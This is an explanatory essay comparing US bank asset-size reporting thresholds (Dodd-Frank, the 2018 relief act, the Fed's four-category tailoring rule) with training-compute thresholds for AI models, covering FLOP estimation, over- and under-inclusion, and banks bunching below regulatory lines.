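# Size thresholds for bank reporting and compute thresholds for AI reporting

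## Asset size and training compute as triggers for reporting

Regulators often use a single measured quantity to decide which firms must report to them. In the United States, a bank's total assets determine how much detail it puts in its quarterly reports, how often examiners visit it and, if it is very large, whether it must undergo stress tests. Several newer laws on artificial intelligence (AI) use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, in a similar way. When the threshold is a fixed number, or bright line, a firm's duty depends only on which side of it the firm falls, so no official has to judge the individual case.

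Regulators use asset size and training compute as proxies for risks that are hard to measure. Both quantities are easy to measure and tend to rise with the risk. Bank supervisors want to prevent failures that cost taxpayers money or spread through the financial system. AI regulators want early notice of models that could cause large-scale harm, either through misuse or by behaving in ways nobody intended. Problems begin when the proxy no longer rises with the risk. US bank thresholds have a longer record of this than compute thresholds, which are only a few years old. Congress wrote a new set of bank thresholds after the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and raised several of them in 2018.

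### The size of a bank

A bank's assets are what it owns and what others owe it, mostly loans, along with bonds, cash and buildings. Customers' deposits are liabilities, because the bank owes that money back. Many US banks belong to a bank holding company, a parent company that owns one or more banks and sometimes other businesses. *Over the Line* (Labonte and Perkins, 2021), a Congressional Research Service analysis, describes large groups with hundreds or thousands of subsidiaries, including brokers, asset managers and insurance companies. A small bank's holding company often owns only one bank. Total consolidated assets are the sum of assets across the whole group, excluding what the subsidiaries owe each other.

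At the end of 2020, the United States had over 5,000 banks. The median bank held about $300 million in assets, and the largest held over $3 trillion, roughly ten thousand times as much.

Size indicates little about how safe a bank is, so supervisors also look at its capital and liquidity. Capital is what a bank owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses first. Liquidity is a bank's ability to pay customers cash on demand without selling assets at a loss. A bank with plenty of capital on paper can still run out of cash if enough depositors leave in the same week. The liquidity coverage ratio (LCR), a common measure, divides a bank's easily sold assets by the cash it could lose in 30 days of stress, so a bank with $12 billion in government bonds and possible outflows of $10 billion has a ratio of 120%. Stress tests deal mainly with capital. The bank or its supervisor assumes a bad economy,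 such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and calculates the losses on each kind of asset and the capital that would remain. US law imposes stricter requirements on capital, liquidity, stress testing and risk management, called enhanced prudential standards, on banking groups whose assets exceed certain thresholds.

### Counting training compute

A language model consists largely of parameters, which are numerical values that training adjusts repeatedly as it processes a large body of text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations required to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip's speed, by contrast, is the number of operations it performs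 per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second and at that speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

For most language models there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations each parameter requires per token during training. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, offers the formula for some "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for any one token. For these, *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual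 training data, counts only the active parameters. Using the full parameter count would overstate the compute, possibly by a large factor.

The approximation is accurate where published figures allow a check. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens and 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. The approximation gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

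Meta's largest Llama 3 model is a more useful example, because it falls between two thresholds that governments have used. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That agrees with the figure Meta reports. It is nearly four times the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act and well under half the 10^26 threshold in a 2023 US executive order. With the same number of parameters, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach the higher threshold.

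| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute by the formula | Against 10^25 | Against 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10^23 | below | below |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | below | below |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | above | below |

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware it uses. The Commission's second method multiplies together the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak the chips achieve. For example, 20,000 A100s running at 40% of their peak would need about 25 weeks to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

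### The case for a bright line, and the errors that come with it

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer treats a rule as a generalisation that officials follow even where it fits its purpose badly. His example in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) is the minimum driving age. A rule that nobody under sixteen may drive is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it excludes some fifteen-year-olds who would drive well and allows some forty-year-olds who drive terribly. The alternative is to instruct officials to "ensure safe driving" and leave each decision to them.

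One reason to accept a rule that everyone knows to be wrong in some cases is cost. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules typically cost more to write than open-ended standards, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. He adds that people are more likely to follow the law when they can cheaply find out what it requires of them. This argument is strong in banking, where thousands of institutions have to know their position every quarter. Labonte and Perkins make the same case for asset thresholds, arguing that neither a bank nor its regulator needs a complex analysis to find out whether the bank qualifies. A single criterion also leaves less to argue over and gives a bank fewer ways to rearrange its business to qualify for lighter rules.

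Far fewer AI developers are near a compute threshold than banks are near an asset threshold, so the saving in paperwork matters less for AI. Timing matters more. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, from the planned size of the model and its data, but nobody can test a model before it exists. A developer who expects a model to exceed the threshold can, for example, secure its computers against theft before training begins.

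Both proxies also tend to select firms that can afford to comply. Labonte and Perkins give the example of a bank with a staff of 20 that has to hire an accountant because of a new regulation. This would be a heavy burden for that bank, but a large bank with whole departments of accountants would hardly notice it. For AI, Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run would cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26. Their estimates assume a rental price they call optimistic and leave out salaries, but even these amounts are beyond a university laboratory's budget.

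Reporting triggers based on asset size or training compute misclassify some firms and models. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers firms or models that pose little of the risk in question, and under-inclusive when it leaves out ones that pose much of it.

Asset thresholds can be over-inclusive. Politicians often defend them as relief for community banks, which take deposits and make loans in a limited area. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has a research definition of a community bank that considers what a bank does and where it operates as well as its size. Labonte and Perkins report that at the end of 2020 this definition included a bank with almost $23 billion in assets. Many exemptions stop at $10 billion, so that bank was too big for relief meant for community banks. Compute thresholds can similarly include large models with a narrow use. The EU guidelines use a lower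 threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, and a model that only transcribes speech can exceed it. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains, the Commission excludes such specialised models if they lack general capabilities.

Under-inclusion is harder to spot, because regulators receive no reports on the firms and models that the threshold misses. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s, over 1,043 institutions failed in the United States, most of them small. Any one of them would have looked harmless to a regulator concerned with the stability of the whole system. Labonte and Perkins cite an estimate that together they cost taxpayers about $124 billion. An asset threshold applies to each bank separately, so it cannot pick up a risk that many small banks share.

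The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 took about a sixth of the compute of the 405-billion-parameter version, which puts it below the threshold of 10^25 operations. Yet in Meta's own tests it scored 87.5 on following instructions, against 88.6 for the larger model, and 68.0 on competition mathematics, against 73.8. It also beat a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, then a leading model, on ten of the sixteen benchmarks in the comparison. Some of that ability came from the larger model, which Meta used to improve the smaller ones after their main training, and the compute formula for the smaller model does not count the operations used to train the larger one. Benchmark scores do not measure danger, so this is under-inclusion only if the 405-billion-parameter model warranted a regulator's attention. If it did, the 70-billion-parameter model probably did too.

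Officials can more easily exempt a model or bank that a threshold wrongly covers than impose a duty on one that it wrongly misses. Schauer illustrates the difference with a restaurant that has a "No dogs allowed" sign. Admitting a well-behaved guide dog seems a modest exception, while using the same sign to turn away bears and pigs looks more like making up a new rule. The exclusion for specialised AI models is like the exception for the guide dog. Extending a duty to a model or bank below the threshold usually requires a separate legal power, and the firm has good reason to contest it.

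A fixed threshold can also change how firms near it behave. Labonte and Perkins describe a bank with $9.9 billion in assets that would serve its customers best by growing to $10.1 billion, but doesn't grow because of the rules that start at $10 billion. Economists call this a cliff effect. At the end of 2020, 160 banks were up to 5% below one of the thresholds they examined and 128 were up to 5% above, which fits a cliff effect, though they note that regulation may not be the cause. Other banks may prefer to merge and end up well above the threshold, so that savings from their larger size help pay for complying with the additional rules.

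One remedy is to add a second criterion. Labonte and Perkins suggest, as an illustration, that a bank above $10 billion could keep its exemption if it did little trading and held enough capital. The EU's 10^23 threshold already comes with a second criterion, that the model can generate language, images from text or video from text. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that even then the threshold is not absolute. Each addition improves the fit but gives up some of the simplicity that made a bright line attractive.

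### Where banks and models differ

Bank assets are well documented. Banks file their balance sheets with regulators every quarter in public call reports, and outside auditors check the annual accounts of large banks. Many thresholds use a four-quarter average, so one unusual month does not change a bank's status. Supervisors can normally see well in advance that a bank is approaching a threshold, but mergers cause jumps, and deposits and assets surged across the industry during the pandemic. Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2020, the number of banks with less than $500 million in assets fell from 3,770 to 3,404, partly because of mergers and partly because banks outgrew the category.

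Training compute isn't documented in this way. The developer knows the figure, and the company that rents out the chips may know much of it. Heim and Koessler count this as an advantage, because a chip provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Others may be unable to work out the figure. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model may become responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The law firm Freshfields notes that the guidelines provide a substitute figure for companies that cannot find out or estimate the original amount.

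Even the developer's own compute figure is an estimate. The Commission accepts any method that the provider judges accurate to within 30%, so a reported 9 × 10^24 could mean actual compute of 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, and the top of that range is above the 10^25 threshold. A bank could not report $90 billion in assets with the same margin of error, which would allow a true figure of up to $117 billion.

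Bank assets and training compute also grow differently. A bank grows through thousands of loans and deposits over many years, and it can shrink again. A model's training compute depends largely on one decision about one training run, and the total cannot fall afterwards. The largest Llama 3 model used almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model, released the year before. A developer can therefore go from far below a compute threshold to far above it in a single product generation, whereas a bank threshold can stay roughly where it is for a decade and still separate large banks from small ones.

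The most important difference is that asset size is more closely tied to harm than training compute is. Size is a poor guide to whether a bank will fail, but it directly affects how much damage a failure would do. If a bank with $500 billion in assets fails, more depositors, borrowers and other banks suffer than if a bank with $500 million does. For training compute, Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with a model's loss (a measure of its prediction errors, which falls as the model improves), loss correlates with capabilities, and capabilities correlate with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and the last depends heavily on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself.

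This is why they recommend using compute thresholds only as an initial filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and testing the models themselves to decide which safety measures they need. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) reach the same view in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* after comparing compute with the alternatives. They consider capabilities a better proxy, though harder to evaluate, and direct estimates of risk ideal in theory but still too unreliable to base decisions on. A bank regulator who misjudges how likely a large bank is to fail has still picked out a bank whose failure would be expensive, but if compute turns out to be a bad guide to what a model can do, an AI regulator who relies on it has not necessarily picked out a model that could cause serious harm.

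## 2010-2017: The first post-crisis asset lines and how banks reacted

During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the US government rescued several large financial firms because officials feared that the firms' collapse would bring down others. Congress responded with the *Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (2010), which became law on July 21. One of its stated aims was to end "too big to fail", the expectation that the government will save a firm because of its size. Section 165 of the act required the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, to write stricter standards for bank holding companies with total consolidated assets of $50 billion or more. The U.S. Code (2017) gives the purpose of these standards as preventing or mitigating risks to financial stability from "large, interconnected financial institutions", but the asset threshold measures only size.

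### What began at $10 billion and at $50 billion

Much of the work section 165 created was reporting. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (December 2017) describes the duties. A bank above $50 billion had to send the Fed an annual capital plan that included the dividends it expected to pay. The Fed also ran its own stress test of the bank. If the Fed rejected the plan, the bank could pay no dividends until the Fed approved a new one. The bank also had to write a resolution plan, or "living will", explaining how it could go through bankruptcy without government support. Some resolution plans ran to tens of thousands of pages.

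The duties at $10 billion were lighter. A bank had to run its own stress test, and a publicly traded one needed a risk committee on its board. But other parts of Dodd-Frank also started at $10 billion, capping the fees a bank could charge shops for debit card payments and putting it under the supervision of the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

| Duty under section 165 | Starts at | Position at the end of 2017 |
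|---|---|---|
| Stress test run by the bank | $10 billion | in force since 2013 |
| Risk committee on the board | $10 billion | in force since 2015 |
| Stress test run by the Fed | $50 billion | in force since 2013 |
| Resolution plan | $50 billion | fully in force since the end of 2013 |
| Monthly liquidity stress tests | $50 billion | in force since 2015 |
| Limit on exposure to any one counterparty | $50 billion | proposed, not final |
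| Reports on credit exposures | $50 billion | proposed, not final |

In 2017 the Fed's stress test covered, or would soon cover, 27 US holding companies and the US arms of 12 foreign banks. The largest, JPMorgan Chase, had about $2.6 trillion in assets, and the smallest, CIT Group, had $50 billion.

Coverage also depended on legal form. The standards applied to bank holding companies, so a bank without one was not covered, whatever its size. Zions, a regional bank with about $65 billion in assets, eliminated its holding company in 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*, it reportedly did so to escape the standards.

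### Why Congress chose these figures

No surviving calculation shows that banks become dangerous at $50 billion. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, said in 2011 that Congress had deliberately set the line well below the size of any firm that people thought too big to fail. If the line had covered only the dangerous banks, it would have served as an official list of them, and investors might have assumed that the government would rescue any bank on it. The Senate Banking Committee (2010) likewise wrote in its report on the bill that the graduated standards were "intended to avoid identification of any bank holding company as systemically significant".

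The Clearing House, an association of large banks, gave a less flattering account, which the Congressional Research Service summarises. An early version of the Senate bill would have left the Fed supervising only holding companies above $50 billion. Congress dropped that plan in drafting but kept the number. According to the Clearing House, the Senate committee had picked $50 billion because smaller banks did little business outside banking, which is a separate question from whether their failure would spread. Both accounts could be true, since a number left over from an earlier plan can still be useful. The Congressional Research Service gives no explanation for the $10 billion line.

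Congress didn't index either figure. Prices, national income and bank assets all tend to rise, so a fixed line covers more banks each year even if none of them becomes more important. *Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) reports average asset growth of 7.7% a year for US banks with more than $1 billion in assets. At that rate, a bank with $40 billion reaches $50 billion in about three years. Two Senate bills from 2015–2016 would have raised the line and tied it to gross domestic product, but neither became law.

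### How to detect bunching

When a threshold has a cliff effect, more banks end up just below it and fewer just above it than would without the rule, a pattern economists call bunching. To detect bunching, a researcher has to estimate how many banks of each size there would have been without the rule. Labonte and Perkins counted more banks just below the thresholds than just above them in 2020, but this count is hard to interpret because smaller banks outnumber larger ones almost everywhere on the size scale.

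Alvero and colleagues studied the regulatory reports of banks and holding companies from 2001 to 2019, about 40,000 quarterly observations. Before Dodd-Frank, the number of banks fell smoothly as size rose, and on logarithmic scales the plot was close to a straight line. After the act, bulges appeared just below $10 billion and $50 billion. The researchers found no bulge at either size before 2010. They also found none afterwards at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new duties began, which suggests that managers were not simply choosing round numbers.

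They then worked backwards from the bulges to the cost of the rules. In their model, crossing a threshold costs a bank a share τ of its profits. Staying below it also costs something, because a smaller bank makes fewer loans. For one bank, the marginal bank, the two costs are equal. Banks that would naturally be a little smaller than the marginal bank shrink to the threshold, and bigger ones cross it and pay. If A is the marginal bank's natural size divided by the threshold, their formula can be written as:

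τ ≈ 1 − (1 + ln A) / A

Here ln is the natural logarithm. At the $10 billion threshold, a marginal bank with a natural size of $11 billion has A = 1.1, which gives a cost of about 0.43% of profits, close to their estimate of 0.41%. At the $50 billion threshold, they estimated a further 0.11%, with a marginal bank of around $52 billion.

The formula also explains how modest costs can produce visible bunching. Profits barely change when a bank operates slightly below its most profitable size. In this model, a bank that shrinks from $11 billion to $10 billion gives up 9% of its assets but less than 0.5% of its profits. Bunching below a line therefore doesn't show that the rules impose large costs.

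For a bank with $50 billion in assets and average profits, the two costs total $4.16 million a year, about the pay of 52 compliance officers. Banks' own estimates were much higher. Alvero and colleagues cite a survey by *Bank Director* magazine that put the cost of Dodd-Frank at 9.9% of annual profits, and one by the American Action Forum, a think tank, that put it at 1.8%. Banks were lobbying for relief, so they had a reason to exaggerate. But part of the gap may arise because the bunching estimate excludes rules that apply to banks of every size, which banks may well have included in their survey answers.

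Alvero and colleagues took a more direct approach, comparing spending on items such as lawyers, auditors and data processing at banks that were above $10 billion in mid-2010 with spending at smaller banks. None of these expenses rose significantly more at the larger banks after the act. The researchers don't conclude that the rules were free. Holding more capital is costly but doesn't show up as an expense, and banks that avoid the threshold also avoid the spending.

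Bunching is good evidence that some banks respond to a threshold, but weaker evidence of why they do. The stress test, the risk committee requirement, the card-fee cap and the new supervisor all applied at $10 billion, so the estimate measures the response to all four combined, though a bank might have cared only about its card fees. The estimate also provides little evidence about banks far from the threshold, and none about whether the rules made a crisis less likely.

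The evidence is thinner at $50 billion because few banks are that size. In mid-2017, only three of the covered groups had between $50 billion and $75 billion in assets. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog Liberty Street Economics, mentions anecdotes about holding companies staying just below $50 billion and $250 billion. The bunching at $50 billion almost disappeared after Congress loosened the rules in 2018, which supports the link with regulation, although Alvero and colleagues had only a year of data from after the change.

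### Holding back, then jumping over

Researchers have to follow banks over time, rather than rely on a snapshot of their sizes, to learn whether those below a threshold mean to stay there. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) began *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* with an event study, a method that usually infers investors' expectations from share prices around important news. Their results implied that banks above the thresholds would face higher net costs from regulation. They also found that banks just below the thresholds grew their assets and loans more slowly than other banks and charged higher interest on loans.

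Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, also found that banks grew more slowly as they approached $10 billion, then rapidly as they crossed it. They slowed down mainly by taking in fewer new deposits, and their return on assets fell while they waited. Of 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. Much of the bunching at $10 billion therefore probably came from banks delaying their crossing.

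The two teams disagree about who was hurt by the banks' waiting. Bouwman and colleagues found slower lending and higher loan rates, which would hurt borrowers. Ballew and colleagues found that banks mostly held back on buying securities, and saw no unusual change in small business lending or loan rates near the threshold. They also note that the higher rates in the earlier study came from syndicated loans, which are made jointly by several banks and concentrated among the largest ones. The later evidence is therefore more relevant to an ordinary small business.

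When banks did cross the threshold, they often did so by buying another bank, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Nicoletti explained in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that an acquisition spreads that cost over more income-earning assets. If the new duties cost $6 million a year regardless of size, for example, that is 0.06% of assets for a bank with $10 billion and 0.04% for one that has reached $15 billion through an acquisition. A bank that grows only slightly past the threshold takes on the full cost with almost no extra income to cover it.

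Nicoletti, Iselin and Ballew (2018), in *Bright Lines*, reported that banks approaching $10 billion after Dodd-Frank were more likely to make an acquisition than similar banks had been before it. They also paid more and bought bigger targets. The later paper reported that the targets were also riskier. These results suggest that the line encouraged some banks to become larger and take on more risk than they otherwise would have, even though the law was meant to reduce the dangers of size.

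It is less certain how much of this merger activity the line caused. Marsh and Jacobs, in research for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found that mergers were the main driver of asset growth at individual banks before the pandemic. Many banks near $10 billion would therefore have bought others anyway. Ballew and colleagues allowed for this by comparing changes near the threshold with changes at banks further away. However, when they controlled for each bank's fixed characteristics, the effects stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant. Their results also provide little evidence about the $50 billion line, where they counted only 25 acquisitions.

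The fixed cost also complicates the bunching estimates. Alvero and colleagues treat the cost as a percentage of profits. This makes little difference for banks at the threshold but a large difference for very large banks, because a fixed cost would be a trivial share of their profits.

### The argument over the $50 billion line

By 2017 many people, including some who had helped write or enforce the law, thought $50 billion was too low. Barney Frank, the congressman who was one of the act's two namesakes, reportedly suggested $125 billion with indexing. Tarullo had suggested $100 billion in 2014. Gary Cohn, President Trump's chief economic adviser, reportedly wanted at least $200 billion. The Fed could not raise the threshold by itself, because the act fixed it at $50 billion for the Fed's own stress tests, capital planning and liquidity rules.

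Their main complaint was that the line treated a simple regional lender like a complex Wall Street bank. Regulators already had a way to compare the two, a score they use to identify global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), those whose failure could damage the world financial system. The score combines twelve indicators, covering size, links to other financial firms, payments, derivatives and cross-border business, among other things. It measures a bank's average share of the world total in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. A bank scoring above 130 is a G-SIB. The Congressional Research Service calculated scores for the end of 2015, including these:

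| Group | Assets | Score |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | $2,352 billion | 464 |
| Capital One | $334 billion | 20 |
| State Street | $245 billion | 148 |
| Citizens Financial | $139 billion | 7 |
| Northern Trust | $117 billion | 56 |
| Zions | $60 billion | 3 |
| Deutsche Bank Trust | $54 billion | 23 |

JPMorgan was about 39 times the size of Zions, but its systemic importance score was about 155 times as high. Of the eight groups with less than $100 billion, seven scored 7 or lower. If the $50 billion line was meant to identify systemically important banks, this is strong evidence that it included too many. Zions had to prepare many of the same kinds of plan as JPMorgan, and the fixed costs took a larger share of its income. Some duties also overlapped. For example, a bank above $50 billion had to run its own stress test and also undergo the Fed's. Keith Noreika, then acting head of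 the national bank regulator, argued that the jump in costs discouraged mid-sized banks from growing and so protected the largest banks from competition.

The table gives less support for simply raising the threshold. State Street, which mainly looks after securities for other investors, was smaller than Capital One but scored seven times as high, and a $250 billion threshold would have excluded State Street. There was also no obvious place for a new threshold based on the banks' sizes. The only large gaps were near the top, between U.S. Bancorp at $464 billion and Morgan Stanley at $841 billion, and between Goldman Sachs at $907 billion and Citigroup at almost $1.9 trillion.

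Some in Congress wanted regulators to use judgement instead of an asset threshold. The House Financial Services Committee (2016) reported on a bill, H.R. 1309, that would have had a council of regulators decide case by case which banks needed the stricter standards. The council already had this power over insurers and other non-banks, but its record was discouraging. It had designated four firms, and by the end of 2017 three of those designations had ended, one after the insurer MetLife won in court.

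Defenders of the $50 billion line said critics exaggerated how uniformly regulators treated the banks above it. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, stressed that the Fed already varied the rules by size and complexity. Banks between $50 billion and $250 billion had a milder liquidity coverage ratio, and in 2017 the Fed dropped part of its capital review for the simpler ones. The economist Simon Johnson noted that total assets could make a bank look smaller than it was. Of nine banks with between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets in 2014, six exceeded $100 billion once he added exposures that do not appear on the balance sheet, such as promises to lend.

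The government also lost money on its crisis investments in two mid-sized banks, Ally Financial and CIT Group, although nobody had considered either systemically important. Tarullo added that the failure of a mid-sized bank could cut off credit in one region or industry even if the national system held up.

The remaining objection was that several mid-sized banks might fail together. Regional lenders hold similar loans and raise money in similar ways, so the same problem may cause several to fail, as happened to savings and loan institutions in the 1980s. In June 2017 the 26 covered groups with less than $250 billion held about $3.7 trillion in assets, well over JPMorgan's total. The G-SIB scores make the danger look smaller. Each score is a share of a world total, so scores can be added, and five regional lenders (Citizens, Fifth Third, KeyCorp, Regions and M&T) had a combined 39 at the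 end of 2015, slightly below U.S. Bancorp's score alone and far short of 130. But the scores measure only how much business a bank does. They don't measure how likely several banks are to fail at once, or whether depositors who see one regional bank fail will start withdrawing from the next.

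## 2018-2019: Higher thresholds and four categories of bank

Congress raised the $50 billion threshold in the spring of 2018 with votes from both parties. The Senate passed the bill by 67 to 31 in March and the House by 258 to 159 in May, according to NYU's *"Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act" is Enacted*. Section 401 of the act (EGRRCPA) rewrote the thresholds in section 165 of Dodd-Frank. For banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, Congress left most of the decisions to the Fed, which made them in October 2019 in regulations known as the tailoring rule.

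### Section 401, step by step

Section 401 raised the general threshold for enhanced prudential standards from $50 billion to $250 billion in two stages. Groups with less than $100 billion left the regime as soon as the act became law. For groups between $100 billion and $250 billion, the change took effect 18 months later, in November 2019, which gave the Fed time to decide which standards to keep for them. G-SIBs such as State Street stayed in the regime even if they had less than $250 billion. In September 2018, the Congressional Research Service listed five groups between $50 billion and $100 billion, including Silicon Valley Bank, which later grew past $100 billion and failed in 2023.

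For banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, section 401 reversed the default. The original Dodd-Frank Act applied the standards and let the Fed soften them, whereas most now applied only if the Fed acted. The Federal Reserve's *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019), the main document of the tailoring rule, sets out the conditions. The Fed had to find that a standard was appropriate, either to limit risks to financial stability or to promote the "safety and soundness" of the bank. It also had to consider the bank's capital structure, riskiness, complexity, activities and size. The second ground gave the Fed a good deal of room, because it could apply a standard that would help keep the bank itself sound without showing that the bank's failure would spread.

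Two requirements remained mandatory below $250 billion. The Fed had to run periodic stress tests of groups with $100 billion or more, and publicly traded groups needed a risk committee, although the threshold for the committee rose from $10 billion to $50 billion.

Section 401 made larger changes to the stress tests that banks run themselves. It raised the asset threshold for these tests from $10 billion to $250 billion and replaced "annual" with "periodic". It also cut the minimum number of scenarios from three to two, dropping the middle one between the expected path of the economy and a severe recession.

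EGRRCPA also shortened an ordinary report, the call report. Section 205 ("Short form call reports", Congressional Record, 2018) let banks with less than $5 billion in assets file a reduced version for the first and third quarters. Most of the country's banks were below that threshold. Regulators still received the longer version twice a year, but they lost some detail in between.

Congress did not index the new thresholds either. At the average growth rate that Alvero and colleagues reported, a bank with $60 billion would reach $100 billion in about seven years.

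### Four categories

The Fed published a proposal for US banks in October 2018 and another for foreign banks in April 2019, and received about 50 comments on the two. The final rule sorted banking groups with $100 billion or more in assets into four categories. A group with high enough figures on certain risk indicators went into a stricter category than its size alone required. The last column of the table uses the Congressional Research Service's list from September 2018.

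| Category | Enters by size | Enters by another measure | US groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | no size line | G-SIB score of 130 or more | eight, including JPMorgan Chase and State Street |
| II | $700 billion | $75 billion of cross-border activity | Northern Trust |
| III | $250 billion | $75 billion of short-term wholesale funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure | U.S. Bancorp, PNC, Capital One, Charles Schwab |
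| IV | $100 billion | none | eleven, including Citizens, KeyCorp and Regions |

Cross-border activity is the sum of what a group owes abroad and what people abroad owe it. The Fed counted it because, when a bank fails, laws in different countries may stop money from moving between them. Short-term wholesale funding is money due within a year that comes mainly from financial firms and other large, sophisticated lenders, who can withdraw it quickly. The Fed gives less stable types of this funding more weight. Off-balance-sheet exposure includes derivatives and promises to lend. Companies draw on those promises in a crisis, when a bank is short of cash.

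Nonbank assets are those held by subsidiaries that are not banks, such as brokerages. This indicator depends on which part of the group owns an asset, so a Treasury bond counts if the group's brokerage owns it but not if its bank does. Several commenters called this a poor measure of risk. The Fed replied that it wanted to capture complicated corporate structures, and that sorting the assets by type of activity would have required data that banks did not report.

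Commenters also asked why the Federal Reserve had chosen $75 billion. The Fed explained that this equals between 30% and 75% of total assets for a bank with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets, so any bank that reached it would have a substantial concentration of that risk. The weakness of a fixed dollar amount is that smaller banks can take on more of the risk relative to their size. A bank with $240 billion in assets moves to a stricter category when its wholesale funding reaches 31% of its assets, but a bank with $110 billion doesn't move until 68%. For the $700 billion threshold, the Fed pointed to Wachovia, which was in distress and had $780 billion in assets when another bank bought it during the financial crisis.

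The Fed had considered using a single systemic importance score for every category, as it did for G-SIBs. Most commenters preferred separate indicators because they were simpler and easier to predict. The Fed also rejected a weighted average of the indicators, reasoning that a very high figure for one risk justifies stricter rules even if the others are low.

The scheme was therefore not based purely on size. Congress had debated whether regulators should use an asset threshold or their own judgement, and the Fed took a middle course by setting fixed thresholds for several measures. In practice, though, of the 16 US groups in Categories II to IV in September 2018, only Northern Trust was there because of a measure other than total assets.

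A bank's category depended on its average over four quarters. A bank that reported assets of $85 billion, $95 billion, $105 billion and $110 billion would average just under $99 billion, so it would still be outside Category IV despite two quarters above the $100 billion threshold. Moving to a lower category was harder, because the bank had to be below the threshold in each of four consecutive quarters. The Fed rejected requests for case-by-case exceptions, arguing that discretion would make the rules less predictable and weaken banks' incentive to manage their long-term risks.

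Some commenters wanted the thresholds to be indexed automatically. The Fed could not index the $100 billion and $250 billion thresholds, which were set by statute, and it declined to index the others because doing so would add complexity and uncertainty. Instead, it promised periodic reviews with public comment, and regulators considered revisions in 2026.

### Risks the indicators left out

Federal insurance generally covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so a company with $10 million in its account has good reason to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. None of the indicators measured the share of a bank's deposits above the insurance limit. The wholesale funding indicator included some of these deposits, and the Fed refused a request to exclude the checking and savings accounts of wholesale customers. But the indicator's weights reduced how much these deposits counted. Sweep deposits,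 which are customers' spare cash that a broker moves automatically into a bank, counted at 25% of their value. A bank would have needed $300 billion of them to reach the $75 billion threshold through sweep deposits alone, and its size would already have put it in Category III.

None of the indicators measured interest-rate exposure. When market rates rise, existing bonds with lower rates lose value. A ten-year bond paying 2% a year falls to about 84% of its face value if the market rate for such bonds goes to 4%, even if nobody doubts that the borrower will pay. A bank could hold $75 billion of these bonds and they would count only towards the size indicator. The bonds could be US Treasuries, which regulators treat as free of credit risk.

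The indicators measured levels, so they also missed fast growth. The Fed acknowledged in the same document that a growing bank may need stronger risk management and better systems, but a bank that had doubled in size in two years would be in the same category as one that had stayed the same size for twenty. The indicators also didn't capture the possibility that several regional banks would get into trouble together, which had worried defenders of the $50 billion line.

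The indicators did not include interest-rate risk or uninsured deposits, so neither could automatically move a bank into a stricter category. Category IV banks still had to run their own liquidity stress tests and hold a buffer of easily sold assets based on the results. Examiners could also raise concerns about either risk at any bank, but a supervisor had to notice the problem and decide to act on it.

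One commenter tested the indicators against SRISK, an estimate of how much capital a bank would lack after a steep fall in share prices, and found that only cross-border activity and short-term wholesale funding rose with it. The Fed answered that SRISK assumes a market crash, so it does not measure the chance that a single large bank fails for reasons specific to it. This objection is fair, but the indicators were not designed to estimate that chance either. The Fed's evidence for size included a correlation of over 90% between banks' total assets and their trading assets from 2005 to 2018. The largest banks probably account for much of that correlation, which makes it a weak guide to differences between banks with $100 billion and $250 billion in assets.

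### What each category had to report

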